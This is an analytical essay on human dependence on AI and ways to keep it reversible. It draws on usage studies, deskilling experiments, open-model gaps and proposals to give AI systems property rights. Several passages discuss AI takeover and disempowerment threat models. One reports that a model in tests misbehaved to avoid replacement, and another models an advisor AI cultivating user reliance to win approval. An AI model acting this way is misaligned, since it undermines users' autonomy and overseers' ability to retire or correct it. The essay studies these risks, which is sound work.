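In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of lost autonomy in about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. To protect users' privacy, AI models read the conversations. A small model discarded those with little bearing on the subject, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest on several scales from "none" to "severe". In a check against human ratings, more than 95% of the larger model's ratings came within one level.

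Three of the scales covered "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation distorts a user's beliefs, replaces the user's moral judgment with the AI's, or lets the AI make decisions that depend on the user's values. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, distorted beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations, according to Anthropic's summary of the results.

Another scale measured reliance. A moderate rating meant the user had difficulty functioning without AI and became distressed when it was unavailable, and a severe rating meant the user could not function without it. Roughly one conversation in 500 was rated moderate and about one in 2,500 was rated severe.

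The researchers looked more closely at 3,850 conversations with moderate or severe reliance, nearly all of which involved intensive use. Many users dismissed other help, such as therapy or family, as inadequate, and many worried about message limits or about losing a conversation. Some asked for guidance on matters as small as whether to shower or eat first. In about a quarter of the conversations, the user's other sources of support were absent or estranged, or the user had rejected them. These users would find withdrawal very hard, because they want a great deal from the AI system and have almost no other support.

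The rates count conversations, and heavy users have more of those than light users, so the rates don't measure how many people depend on AI. They also miss much of the dependence that arises at work. If a programmer could no longer write software without Claude, the first screening would probably have excluded their conversations as technical.

Sharma and colleagues also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Users approved of conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more often than average. They approved less often than average when they showed signs of having acted against their own values on the AI's advice, often because they regretted what they had done. But users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs continued to approve. Anthropic stresses in its summary that users mostly asked the AI for direction and gave up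 their judgment willingly.

Users have come to find being told what to do agreeable, but they still need it. This resembles cost reduction, although the researchers don't use the term. Users' approval is weak evidence of this, because deferring can be sensible, as when a patient defers to a doctor. Disempowerment potential became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not tell whether users' behaviour had changed or only the kind of user who leaves ratings.

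Sharma and colleagues do not count every lost skill as disempowering. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS can still see the world accurately and act on their own values. Under Emerson's theory, this person would still be more dependent than before. The dependence is harmless as long as nobody who controls the satellites uses it to extract something from the user. A person can therefore score well on all the study's measures and still be unable to refuse a supplier's terms.

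### What people can do once AI is gone

Experiments that take AI away give a more direct measure of how well people could manage without it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in total. In one, 354 Americans worked through fifteen fraction problems. About half had an AI assistant for the first twelve and then lost it without warning. On the last three, this group solved 57% of the problems and skipped 20%, while people who had worked alone throughout solved 74% and skipped 11%. Wrong answers carried no penalty, so people who skipped a problem were choosing not to try it.

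The gap was probably exaggerated. The researchers excluded people who could not do simple fractions, but people with the assistant could use it to pass that check. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with 667 people and tested everyone's ability beforehand. This time the group that had lost the assistant solved 71% and the other group 77%, and the difference in skipping was small enough to be chance.

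How people had used the assistant seemed to matter more than whether they had it. The 61% who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as people who had worked alone. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so other differences between them may explain the result.

In Emerson's terms, a lower solve rate means lower availability, because people are less able to reach the goal by themselves. Giving up sooner may reflect a change in what they want, since Liu and colleagues suggest that AI teaches people to expect immediate answers. If so, even ten or fifteen minutes of use can increase dependence in both ways, at least for a while. The experiments don't show how long the effect lasts, and the assisted group may have done worse partly because it had less practice.

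Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, varied the cost of requesting AI help with logic puzzles. Participants asked for help more often when the cost was low, and those who asked did worse after the help was removed. Participants who worked more on their own while AI was available tended to gain more skill. A small cost might therefore reduce reliance without a ban, although the results do not establish that asking for help caused the worse performance later.

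Evidence from real work comes from a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out possible growths during colonoscopies. The study compared procedures done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of the 795 procedures before and 22.4% of the 648 after. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives these figures and warns that a change in the patients, the season or some longer trend could also explain the fall. The Hospitalist reported that detection fell at all four centres, though by very different amounts.

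A newer and larger study found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted procedures that found a polyp of at least five millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
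|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group was clearly better or worse afterwards than at the start. The experienced doctors' results are compatible with anything from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise, so a moderate loss of skill remains possible. They also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it. Several of the less experienced doctors did very few procedures in the last phase.

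AI might even help people learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reported better results in later colonoscopies by doctors who had trained with AI, but it studied only six doctors. Overall, the evidence supports a risk of skill loss that depends on the task and on how much of the work people still do themselves, but not the claim that using AI inevitably destroys the ability to manage without it.

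### Why it is costly to withdraw alone

An individual who gives up AI at home bears the loss and decides whether it is worth it, but how much a firm needs AI depends partly on its competitors' choices.

Suppose that two translation firms each earn 10 without AI. If only one adopts it, that firm earns 14 and the other earns 4. If both adopt it, prices fall and each earns 8. Each firm therefore earns more by using AI, whatever the other does, even though both end up earning less than before. Once both use it, a firm that stops alone drops from 8 to 4. To withdraw in Emerson's sense, its owners would have to stop wanting the business. Customers enjoy the lower prices and have little reason to want the firms to stop. A state whose rivals use AI in their armed forces is in a similar position, with more at stake.

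*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that pressures of this kind could lead humanity to lose its influence over the future even if no AI system seizes power. On this account, economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today because people deliberately steer them, by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also depend on human work and thought, so they have to keep people reasonably well provided for. If AI replaces that work, this dependence ends, and people's deliberate influence weakens too. Workers have less money to spend, strikes lose their force, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens.

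Those who resist relying on AI put themselves at a disadvantage. For example, a firm that keeps people closely involved in its decisions will be slower than one that lets AI decide. People can also begin to lose skills before AI can do the work. Once people expect AI to take over an occupation, fewer of them train for it and employers invest less in teaching it, which makes the takeover more likely. A society could therefore lose the skills it would need to take work back from AI before it has even handed that work over.

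Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people would notice and agree to stop, because companies profiting from AI would use their wealth to shape laws and public opinion, which would make them richer still. They think nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the outcome.

A stronger reply is that competition rewards whatever the rules allow, and a rule can bind every competitor at once. Barnett (2024), in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, mentions cheating with ChatGPT, which spread among students because it worked. Schools could require students to do their work under supervision and without AI. A student who is the only one to give up AI gets worse marks than the others, but under such a rule nobody falls behind, and everyone keeps practising. Treaties and local votes can bind states and firms in the same way, although they are a form of coalition.

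This reply depends on people still controlling the institutions that make the rules, and Kulveit and colleagues expect them to lose that control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) helps locate the disagreement by distinguishing three steps: handing authority to AI, losing meaningful influence as a result, and losing every realistic means of getting it back. Each step needs its own evidence. Competition makes the handover likely, and the studies of skill loss suggest one way it could become harder to undo. None of this evidence shows that people would permanently lose the means of recovery.

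### Keeping delegation reversible

Sienicki and Sienicki name three things that can keep reliance on AI reversible: effective decision rights, options for replacing the AI, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. In a hospital that uses AI to read scans, someone would need the authority to switch the system off and be able to use that authority in practice. The hospital would also need radiologists who still read scans themselves, equipment that works without the AI, and a contract it can end.

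The hospital would also have to rehearse working without AI. Wu and colleagues found that people's results with AI led to overestimates of how they would do without it, so good results from assisted radiologists are poor evidence that the hospital could manage on its own. It could find out by switching the system off for a day every few months and measuring the radiologists' results. The Norwegian clinics did something similar when they kept counting polyps after taking the AI away.

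Rehearsals and spare staff cost money, so a hospital under competitive pressure will be tempted to cut them. A regulator could remove that temptation by requiring every hospital to keep both.

How quickly people can return also matters. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models a person who receives advice from an AI system that can do nothing except talk. The person is always free to ignore it. Let r be the fraction of the person's behaviour that follows the advice. After each round of advice,

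new r = (1 − f) × r + g × (1 − r)

Here g is how much the latest message strengthens reliance, and f is how quickly reliance fades. If, for illustration, g is 0.1 and f is 0.02, reliance starting from zero passes one half after eight rounds. If the messages then stop strengthening reliance, it takes another 35 rounds to halve. If f is zero, reliance never fades.

Oberman shows that an AI system rewarded for the user's approval in each round can do best by building up reliance first, if the relationship lasts long enough. In one example, the best strategy switches from just answering to cultivating reliance when a session goes from fifteen rounds to sixteen. Resetting the system's memory often enough removes this incentive, and a cap on r limits how much control the person can lose. Neither measure reverses the effects of advice the person has already followed.

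Whether real training creates such an incentive is uncertain. Sharma and colleagues tested a model of the kind that scores an assistant's answers during training, using 360 prompts written to invite disempowering replies. Selecting the answers it scored highest did not change the rate of such replies much. Oberman's model also compares the person with someone whose unaided ability never declines. If skills fade with disuse, regaining independence from AI takes longer than the formula implies.

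### Whether AI would leave people alone

If people overcome all these difficulties and no longer need AI, they are left with Mohseni's disagreement point. That point equals life before AI only if AI leaves them and their resources alone.

Barnett is fairly optimistic about this. In the near term, an AI system that attacked people would risk retaliation, because people still control most of the physical world. Later, when AI does most of the work, harming people would be easier, but AI would have less reason to do it. Barnett compares people's future position with that of hunter-gatherers today, who hardly ever interfere with anyone else's goals, so few people have a reason to work against them. If hunter-gatherers ran the world's major governments, people who disliked their policies would have a reason to oppose them. By the same logic, AI would have little reason to fight people who have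 withdrawn and hold little power.

The argument works best against the fear that AI would attack people as rivals. It works less well if AI has a use for something that people are already using. Farmers and states took over most of the land where hunter-gatherers once lived, without needing to see them as a threat.

Barnett considers a similar objection, that AI might treat people as people treat wild animals, which die when people clear a forest for other purposes. He gives three reasons to expect better. Unlike animals, people can negotiate, trade and make agreements. AI systems might uphold norms that protect weaker parties, since each could one day be weaker than its successors. And people might keep up by enhancing themselves with technology, perhaps even by uploading their minds to computers.

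These reasons are weaker for people who have withdrawn. They can still negotiate, but they have little to offer a party that doesn't need them. Enhancement would mean relying on advanced technology again. Steven Byrnes objected in a reply to Barnett that norms are stable among humans because almost everyone cares about following them. Among AI systems without that motive, only enforcement would hold a norm in place, and the enforcers might defect too. Byrnes added that AI systems indifferent to people could all gain by agreeing to take what people own.

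Barnett answers that AI would create so much wealth that even people who had to give in to threats would probably end up better off than if AI had never existed, perhaps with a comfortable retirement. He acknowledges that he has not fully defended this view. Kulveit and colleagues describe how this could fail to happen. Total output could grow while AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, making even necessities unaffordable. Businesses might also stop maintaining the supply chains people depend on, because serving AI paid better.

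Mohseni's formula for human welfare shows why this is especially a problem for people who withdraw, although Mohseni does not use it this way. People can maintain their welfare on a smaller share of resources only if AI makes that share more productive. Without AI, they need everything they had to live as well as before. Suppose they withdraw and then lose 30% of their resources to higher bidders. Their payoff falls from 0.63 to 1 − e^(−0.7), or about 0.50, a fifth less than before AI. So people who withdraw depend less on AI but need others to leave them more land and energy.

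People could make up the difference by wanting less in general, but only to a point. They can lose interest in instant translations or a chatbot's company, but not in food, warmth and somewhere to live. Competition for the resources that meet those needs affects them whether or not they use AI.

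## Alternatives: other AI systems and human expertise

People who cannot stop wanting what an AI system supplies may still be able to get it elsewhere. In Emerson's second operation, they spread their dependence over more suppliers, so that no single one can take much away by refusing to supply them. An extra supplier lowers the first one's power even if nobody uses it. A law firm that drafts contracts with one company's AI can reject a price rise if it could quickly switch to another system, and the company may not raise the price if it knows this.

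Moving to another AI system is different from going back to lawyers who draft contracts themselves. A firm with a second AI system still depends just as much on AI, as the clinic did after splitting its scans between two AI companies. Competition may even increase that dependence, because cheap and plentiful AI gives firms less reason to train people who can work without it.

### How far downloadable models trail the best closed ones

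The best AI models are closed. Customers reach them through the developer's service, and the developer can raise the price, change the model or cut a customer off. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. Nobody can recall a downloaded copy, so these models are an especially secure alternative if they are good enough.

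Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap in days. For each open model, Raschka took its score on a common index and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached that score. Several leading open models since 2024 were roughly two to six months behind when they came out. Llama 3.1 405B trailed by 71 days, for example, and DeepSeek-R1 by 130. Other measurements from 2026 give similar or somewhat larger gaps:

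| What the comparison covers | Gap |
|---|---|
| General ability, best open model (Kimi K3.1 Pro, Chinese), 3 December | 93 days |
| General ability, best American open model (Amazon Ergo), 3 December | 177 days |
| General ability, average since January | about 4 months |
| Cybersecurity, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Cybersecurity, October | 6 to 7 months |

The first two figures are Raschka's, and the average comes from the research group Epoch AI. The mid-2026 cybersecurity figure is from AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute. AISI had found a gap of 6 to 10 months for earlier open models. The October figure is from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. AISI and Barry used different tests, so their figures do not show that the gap widened again. All these comparisons leave out models that developers have not released, which may be well ahead.

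A short gap limits what a closed supplier can demand. If the law firm loses access to the best closed model in December, it can fall back on roughly what the best public AI could do in early September. It should therefore accept a price rise only up to what those three months of progress are worth to it. For drafting ordinary contracts, that may be very little. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), published by Mozilla, which promotes open source, put the best open model three index points behind the closed leader at 60% of the price. According to Mozilla, either kind of model can do tasks that would take a person less than eight hours, and open models reach tasks of eight to twelve hours about four months after closed ones.

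A three-month delay can matter a lot to a user whose rivals have the newest model. According to the newsletter Interconnects, many people still pay for the most capable model because closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. In Emerson's terms, each open release raises availability, but motivational investment also shifts. By the time an open model can do what earlier closed models did, customers may want something that only the newest closed models can do. People defending computer networks against attackers who use the best models have a particularly strong reason to want the newest one, and the measured gap between open and closed models is longest in cybersecurity.

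Developers may also stop publishing open models. A firm would keep the copies it has, but they would fall further behind every month. The gap is nearly twice as long for a firm that cannot use Chinese models, perhaps because its clients forbid it.

### What it costs to switch

The availability of an alternative depends on how easily a customer can change suppliers as well as on how good the new supplier is. For many businesses, switching is already easy. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) describes companies that divide their work among hundreds of models from dozens of providers, choosing by price, speed, reliability and ability. Such a company may be able to replace a model by changing a setting, although it still has to check that the new model works with its instructions.

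A personal assistant is harder to replace because it accumulates a record of its user. Dorri and Zwick (2025), in *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, apply Emerson's theory to this record and treat the shared history of the relationship as the scarce resource. People forget most of their conversations, while the company behind the assistant can store, search and combine them for years. The assistant can work without its users' memory, but users increasingly need the assistant to remember what they decided or promised.

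If users cannot take an assistant's record of them to another company, leaving means teaching a new assistant everything again and losing an account of their own past. This lets the company charge more than its rivals. As an invented example, suppose a user would pay $120 to avoid starting again and expects to keep an assistant for two years. The current company could charge up to $5 a month more than an equally good rival before switching became worthwhile. If the user could take most of the record along, and so would pay only $12 to avoid starting again, that margin would shrink to 50 cents. The company's advantage grows with the record, which gets longer every month the user stays.

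Dorri and Zwick expect such costs to help leading companies keep their customers and to concentrate the market. They expect a right to transfer one's history, with common technical standards, to weaken the effect. The paper doesn't test these theoretical predictions. It also recommends limits on how long companies keep records and rights to have them deleted, which can work against portability. Moving a full history to a second company makes it easier to leave the first, but then both may hold a detailed account of the user's fears and weaknesses. Deleting the history protects the user from both companies but also removes what made the assistant useful.

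### When rival systems make the same mistakes

If the law firm only wants protection against a price rise or a shutdown, it should prefer a second system that closely resembles the first, because switching will cause little disruption. But close resemblance is a drawback when the firm wants a second opinion, because both systems may misread the same clause.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes. On one public leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. On another, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance. When both models were wrong, they agreed more often if they came from the same company. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies.

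Such resemblance also affects people who never chose an AI system. Kim and colleagues simulated a labour market in which every firm interviews the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm instead used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Good human recruiters would also agree on many unsuitable applicants, so not all of this difference is error. But an applicant whom one model wrongly rejects cannot count on the next firm to judge them fairly just because it uses a different model.

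Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expressed the loss of independence as a number of votes. Nine models from seven developers answered 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. If k is the number of models and r the average correlation between their errors, then

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If the models' errors were uncorrelated (r = 0), nine models would count as nine independent votes. Kohli found r = 0.39, which reduces the nine to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models of the same kind would never raise that number above 1/r, or about 2.6. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas independent models with the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimous and wrong. The test counted the answer most of 100 people had chosen as correct, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of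 ambiguous sentences, but a different test with definite answers gave much the same result.

Buying from different developers helped Kohli's panel very little. The two models whose errors were most alike came from Anthropic and Google. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why more variety can leave the number of shared mistakes nearly unchanged. If two models accept false claims at rates p and q, and their errors have correlation r, then

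share of false claims that both accept = p × q + r × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q))

If two models each accept 10% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept about 4.2% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 3.3%, while keeping it at 0.36 and lowering each model's error rate to 7% reduces it to 2.8%. Gorbett and colleagues found the same drop in correlation when they paired open models from different families, using simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity. Shared acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose slightly. A firm choosing a second system as a check should therefore care more about its accuracy than about who made it.

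Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems and found that all of them failed on 17, or about 5%. Comparing models only in pairs would not show how often they all fail together. On those 17 problems, consulting more of these providers would not have helped. The 5% is uncertain because it rests on so few problems, and a mistake in the answer key would also make every model look wrong. Newer models may solve some of the 17.

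Even when one of several AI systems has the right answer, the user has to know which one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) compared fifteen models. At least one was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, worse than the best single model's 90.5%. Models that failed on a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time, so a wrong majority could easily outvote a model that was right. Chen likewise found that software trained to pick the right model for each question gained almost nothing over always using the single best model. A law firm that used all fifteen models might therefore still need a lawyer to settle their disagreements.

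### What competition among AI systems can win for people

Competition between companies can keep prices low, because each company wants its customers' money. The outcome is less certain if AI systems pursue their own goals and value people only for what they can contribute to them. Mohseni models this as an auction in which several AI systems that do not care about people bid for human help, and people can work with only one of them. The winner gives people a share x of the resources and operates at full productivity, while the losers operate without human help at a fraction θ of full productivity.

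Suppose θ is 0.5. A system that wins by offering people 0.2 keeps 0.8 of its full output, compared with 0.5 if it loses. A rival can therefore offer 0.3 and still gain, and the first can answer with 0.4. The bidding stops at 0.5, where winning is no better than losing. In the earlier example with the same θ, a single AI population with nearly all the bargaining power had to offer only about 0.095, so competition can be worth a great deal to people.

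However, it can only divide what human help adds, which is 1 − θ. The table shows the highest winning bid if AI has made resources four times as productive in human hands, as in the earlier examples. People's payoff before AI was 0.63.

| AI independence (θ) | Highest share people can win | Human payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.86 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.33 |

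Adding AI bidders beyond the second does not change these figures. As AI systems become able to manage without people, each gains less from winning, so they all bid less. The shares in the table also depend on real competition between the AI systems, and would be lower if the systems acted jointly.

The companies that own the AI need customers' money, so customers have a stronger position than the table implies. But many customers earn that money by selling work that AI may learn to do.

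### How human expertise stops being a fallback

If every AI system fails at a task, or every supplier makes the same unwelcome demand, the remaining alternative is people who can do the work themselves. Experts can lose skill when AI does their work. An occupation can also disappear even though all its members are still highly skilled, if nobody replaces those who retire.

The loss may take years to show. Suppose a country has 1,000 specialists who train for ten years and then work for thirty, so about 33 qualify and 33 retire each year. If its schools stop admitting trainees because AI appears to make them unnecessary, people already in training keep the number of specialists at 1,000 for ten years. Then it begins to fall. If the country becomes worried in year 15, when 833 remain, and immediately resumes admissions at the old level, the first new specialists qualify in year 25, when only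 500 are left. The number then stays near 500 until year 40, because new specialists only replace those who retire.

These invented figures make the fallback look better than it is, because they assume that the schools can reopen immediately. Teaching a practical skill requires experienced practitioners and ordinary cases for beginners to learn on. AI is likely to take over the ordinary cases early. A law firm that lets AI write its simple contracts may keep its senior lawyers for the difficult ones but leave its juniors with no way to become senior.

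Human expertise may be a large enough fallback for one customer but much too small for all of them at once. Suppose that human lawyers draft a tenth of a country's contracts and AI drafts the rest. If one firm loses its AI supplier, it can hire some of those lawyers. If all AI suppliers fail or raise their prices together, the same lawyers suddenly have ten times as much work.

People cannot take back every task either. They can return to drafting contracts because they did so before AI, but they could not replace an AI system that reviews a million documents overnight, or one that finds a proof no mathematician could find. For work that only AI has ever done, a customer who wants to leave a supplier can switch to another AI system or give up the service.

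Where human expertise can still serve as a fallback, somebody has to pay for more of it than daily business requires. A single firm has little reason to do so, because it can hope to hire people its competitors have trained. As with hospitals' spare staff, a regulator could require every firm to contribute, by training juniors on real cases without AI or by paying into a common fund. The fund could pay experts to remain available, as some electricity markets pay power stations to stand ready. Demand for the unaided skill needs to be steady, because few people will spend ten years learning something that employers might want only in an emergency.

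Checking AI's work is one source of steady demand for human expertise. Kohli estimates that panels of people are about twice as independent as panels of models. The comparison is rough, since Kohli drew the human panels from the same answers that defined what was correct. But if people make different mistakes from AI, they can be useful checkers even when they are less accurate.

The formula from Gorbett and colleagues illustrates this, again with invented numbers. Suppose an AI system misses 5% of the faulty clauses in a set of contracts. If a second AI system also misses 5%, with an error correlation of 0.6, both miss 3.1%. If a lawyer misses 15%, with a correlation of 0.3, the lawyer and the first system also both miss 3.1%. The lawyer is therefore as good a check as the second system, despite missing three times as many clauses. This benefit depends on the lawyer reading the contract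 independently, because a lawyer who sees the AI's answer first may simply agree with it. A lawyer's review also costs far more than a second AI system, and if AI errors become rare enough, firms may decide that the remaining ones are not worth a lawyer's time.

### When AI frees people from depending on each other

AI can itself be the alternative that reduces someone's dependence on another person. *The Positive Effects of Employee AI Dependence on Voice Behavior* (2025) uses Emerson's theory to study employees and their managers. Employees have traditionally needed managers for guidance, feedback and information. If AI supplies these, employees should need their managers less and feel freer to disagree with them.

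In two experiments, participants played a consultant advising a client on a lemonade business. About half received recommendations from an algorithm, and the rest worked without help. Participants then rated their influence over their supervisor on a five-point scale. Among 172 Americans, the average was 3.49 with the algorithm and 3.28 without it. Among 165 Chinese employees, it was 3.78 with the algorithm and 3.54 without it. The F value reported for the Chinese experiment, 3.14, does not match the reported probability of below 0.001; it corresponds to about 0.08. The reported averages and spreads imply a probability of about 0.01, so the difference is probably not due to chance, but the evidence is weaker than reported.

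The study also surveyed 218 employees in the United States and 285 in China. In both countries, each additional point of AI dependence was associated with 0.11 points more felt power over the manager, and employees who felt more powerful said they spoke up more often. The link between AI dependence and felt power was positive where managers coached a lot, but where they coached little it was negative in the United States and close to zero in China. Emerson's theory predicts much of this pattern, since AI can replace a manager's guidance only if the manager was giving some. It does not explain why Americans whose managers rarely coached felt less powerful as their AI dependence rose. The paper suggests that these employees had less contact with their managers.

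These effects are small and concern how much power employees felt they had. The study did not measure whether managers conceded more often, and in the experiments the supervisor was imaginary. Because the comparison group had no help, advice from a well-informed colleague might have worked as well as the algorithm.

The study defines AI dependence as an employee's belief that doing the job well requires AI. If the employee is right, then by Emerson's definition whoever controls the AI has power over them. The study did not measure this relation. When that power becomes large depends on what happens to the manager's guidance. Suppose the employee values guidance at 8, and the ease of getting it is 4 from the manager, 6 from the AI system and 2 from colleagues. The employee's dependence on each source is 8 divided by the combined ease of the other two.

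| Situation | Dependence on the manager for guidance | Dependence on AI for guidance |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 8/2 = 4 | None |
| AI joins the other sources | 8/(6 + 2) = 1 | 8/(4 + 2) = 1.3 |
| The manager stops coaching, and colleagues' ease falls to 1 | None | 8/1 = 8 |

When AI arrives, the employee depends little on anyone for guidance. The employee comes to depend on AI later, when the older sources of guidance decline because nobody uses them. The AI system is equally good in both situations. An employer can cause this change quickly by deciding that managers no longer need to coach. The decision may look efficient because employees hardly use the coaching by then.

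The employer often controls the AI too, and can withdraw it, change the advice it gives, or record what employees ask. An employee may then feel able to contradict a manager only because of a tool the employer controls.

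## Giving AI systems something they want from people

Withdrawal and alternatives make people depend less on AI. Emerson's third operation, giving status, instead makes the stronger party want more from people, usually through rewards that are easy to give.

Among people, the weaker party has to work with whatever the stronger one already wants. AI developers have more freedom, because training partly determines what an AI system wants. They could try to build a system that wants something only people can give.

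### How status holds a group's most valued members

Emerson illustrated the operation with an imaginary group of five. The group depends most on member A and least on member E. He assumed that other groups also value A highly, and that all five members start out equally keen to belong. A therefore depends on the group least, because A could most easily join another.

| Member | Group's dependence on the member | Member's dependence at first | After the group grants status | After the least valued withdraw |
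|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| E | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

At first A has a power advantage of 5 − 1 = 4 over the group, and B's is 2. The group then honours both until they need its honours as much as it needs them. D and E still need the group more than it needs them, and reach balance only by losing interest in it. Emerson expected this only in groups with little turnover. Where new members keep joining at the bottom, people go on striving for status.

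The figures assume that honours raise A's dependence by exactly the right amount, so they don't show how well status works in practice. But Emerson's definition of dependence implies that status can work only if A values the honours and can't get equally good ones elsewhere.

### What people could offer an AI system

Several things might take the place of status for an AI system. The table applies Emerson's two conditions to them, which Emerson did not do.

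| What people could offer | What the system would lose by breaking with people | Where else it might get the same thing |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Future praise and good ratings | Other AI systems, or ratings it has tampered with |
| Legal standing and property | Future trade, and courts that protect what it owns | Trade among AI systems under their own rules |
| Regular pay | Future pay | Theft, or a rival payer |
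| Continued existence | The chance that people will keep it and run it again | Copies it has made of itself |
| A share in the future | Money that people are holding for it | A later AI system that takes power and rewards it |

In November 2025 Anthropic promised all its publicly released models a form of continued existence by committing to keep their weights for at least as long as the company exists. It also said it would interview models before retiring them and record their preferences, but did not commit to acting on them. One reason was that a model in tests had sometimes misbehaved to avoid being replaced.

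A model that wants to survive has less reason to resist retirement if its weights will be preserved. But Anthropic's promise to preserve weights gives people little power over the model in Emerson's sense, because the promise is unconditional and the model would not forfeit it by misbehaving. A conditional promise would give the model something to lose, but would also bring back the threat of deletion. Storage also offers little to a system that wants to achieve something in the world, since stored weights do nothing until somebody runs them.

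### Rights to trade and own property

The most developed proposal is in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026), which considers AI systems that plan ahead, have goals that conflict with people's, and are powerful enough to threaten people but not to defeat them without risk or loss. Under present law such a system would be its developer's property, so the developer could switch it off, retrain it or take whatever it earned. The system would have little to lose by attacking, so the threat of punishment would not deter it, and people who expected an attack would have reason to strike first.

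Salib and Goldstein represent this with invented payoffs. If people and the AI system leave each other alone, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Attacking gives each side a higher payoff whatever the other does, so both attack and end up worse off than if neither had. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

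A right not to be deleted would not reliably solve the problem. Suppose that exploiting a system that doesn't fight back is worth 5,000 to people and nothing to the system. If the right shifts 1,500 to the system, it does better by obeying than by fighting, which would bring it 1,000. People keep 3,500, which is more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. But if exploitation is worth only 3,999, no transfer can work, because giving the system even 1,000 leaves people with 2,999. People also lose whatever the right gives the system, so the system has reason to doubt that they will keep respecting it.

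Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AI systems rights that corporations already have: to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. These rights would let AI systems and people trade, which benefits both sides. In their example, an AI system that wants only to discover prime numbers pays people, perhaps with the formula for a vaccine, to maintain its servers so that it can spend its computing power on primes. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, after 1,667 trades each has gained more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking. Courts can enforce ordinary contracts one at a time, but they couldn't enforce a contract never to attack, because a successful attacker would leave no court to enforce it.

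By Emerson's definitions, these rights can raise the system's dependence on people without giving it a new goal, because people become useful for the goal it already has. If it ends its relationship with them, it loses their future services and the legal protection of its property.

The total of 1,667 trades assumes that the system has no preference for getting things sooner. Salib and Goldstein say that including one would generally just mean more trades were needed, but this is true only if the preference is weak. If each trade is worth 0.1% less to the system than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3/0.001 = 3,000, so no number of trades will outweigh an attack. A 0.1% chance after each trade that the relationship will end has the same effect. For trade to outweigh an attack with these payoffs, the reduction per trade must be less than 0.06%. A system that makes thousands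 of trades a day could easily meet this condition, but one that trades rarely or expects people to replace it soon might not.

Even when trade is worth more than attack, a side that expects the other to attack does better by attacking too. Salib and Goldstein think that granting the rights openly would help by signaling that people intend to trade.

They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence among people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded with each other have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These findings make the mechanism plausible, but they concern people who remained useful to one another.

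Mohseni replies that the rights will support trade only while trade is worth more to AI than defection, and that the gains from trade disappear as AI stops needing people. Rights can let people benefit from being useful to AI but cannot make them useful. Salib and Goldstein agree that their proposal fails if human work loses all value to AI, though they think this may take much longer than many expect.

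On the podcast AXRP (2026), Guive Assadi argued for AI property rights because AI systems would come to rely on the property system. If the same rules protect everyone, an AI that seizes people's property weakens the protection of its own. But as Steven Byrnes objected to Barnett, AI systems could agree to take only what belongs to people.

### Deals with systems that expect to be replaced

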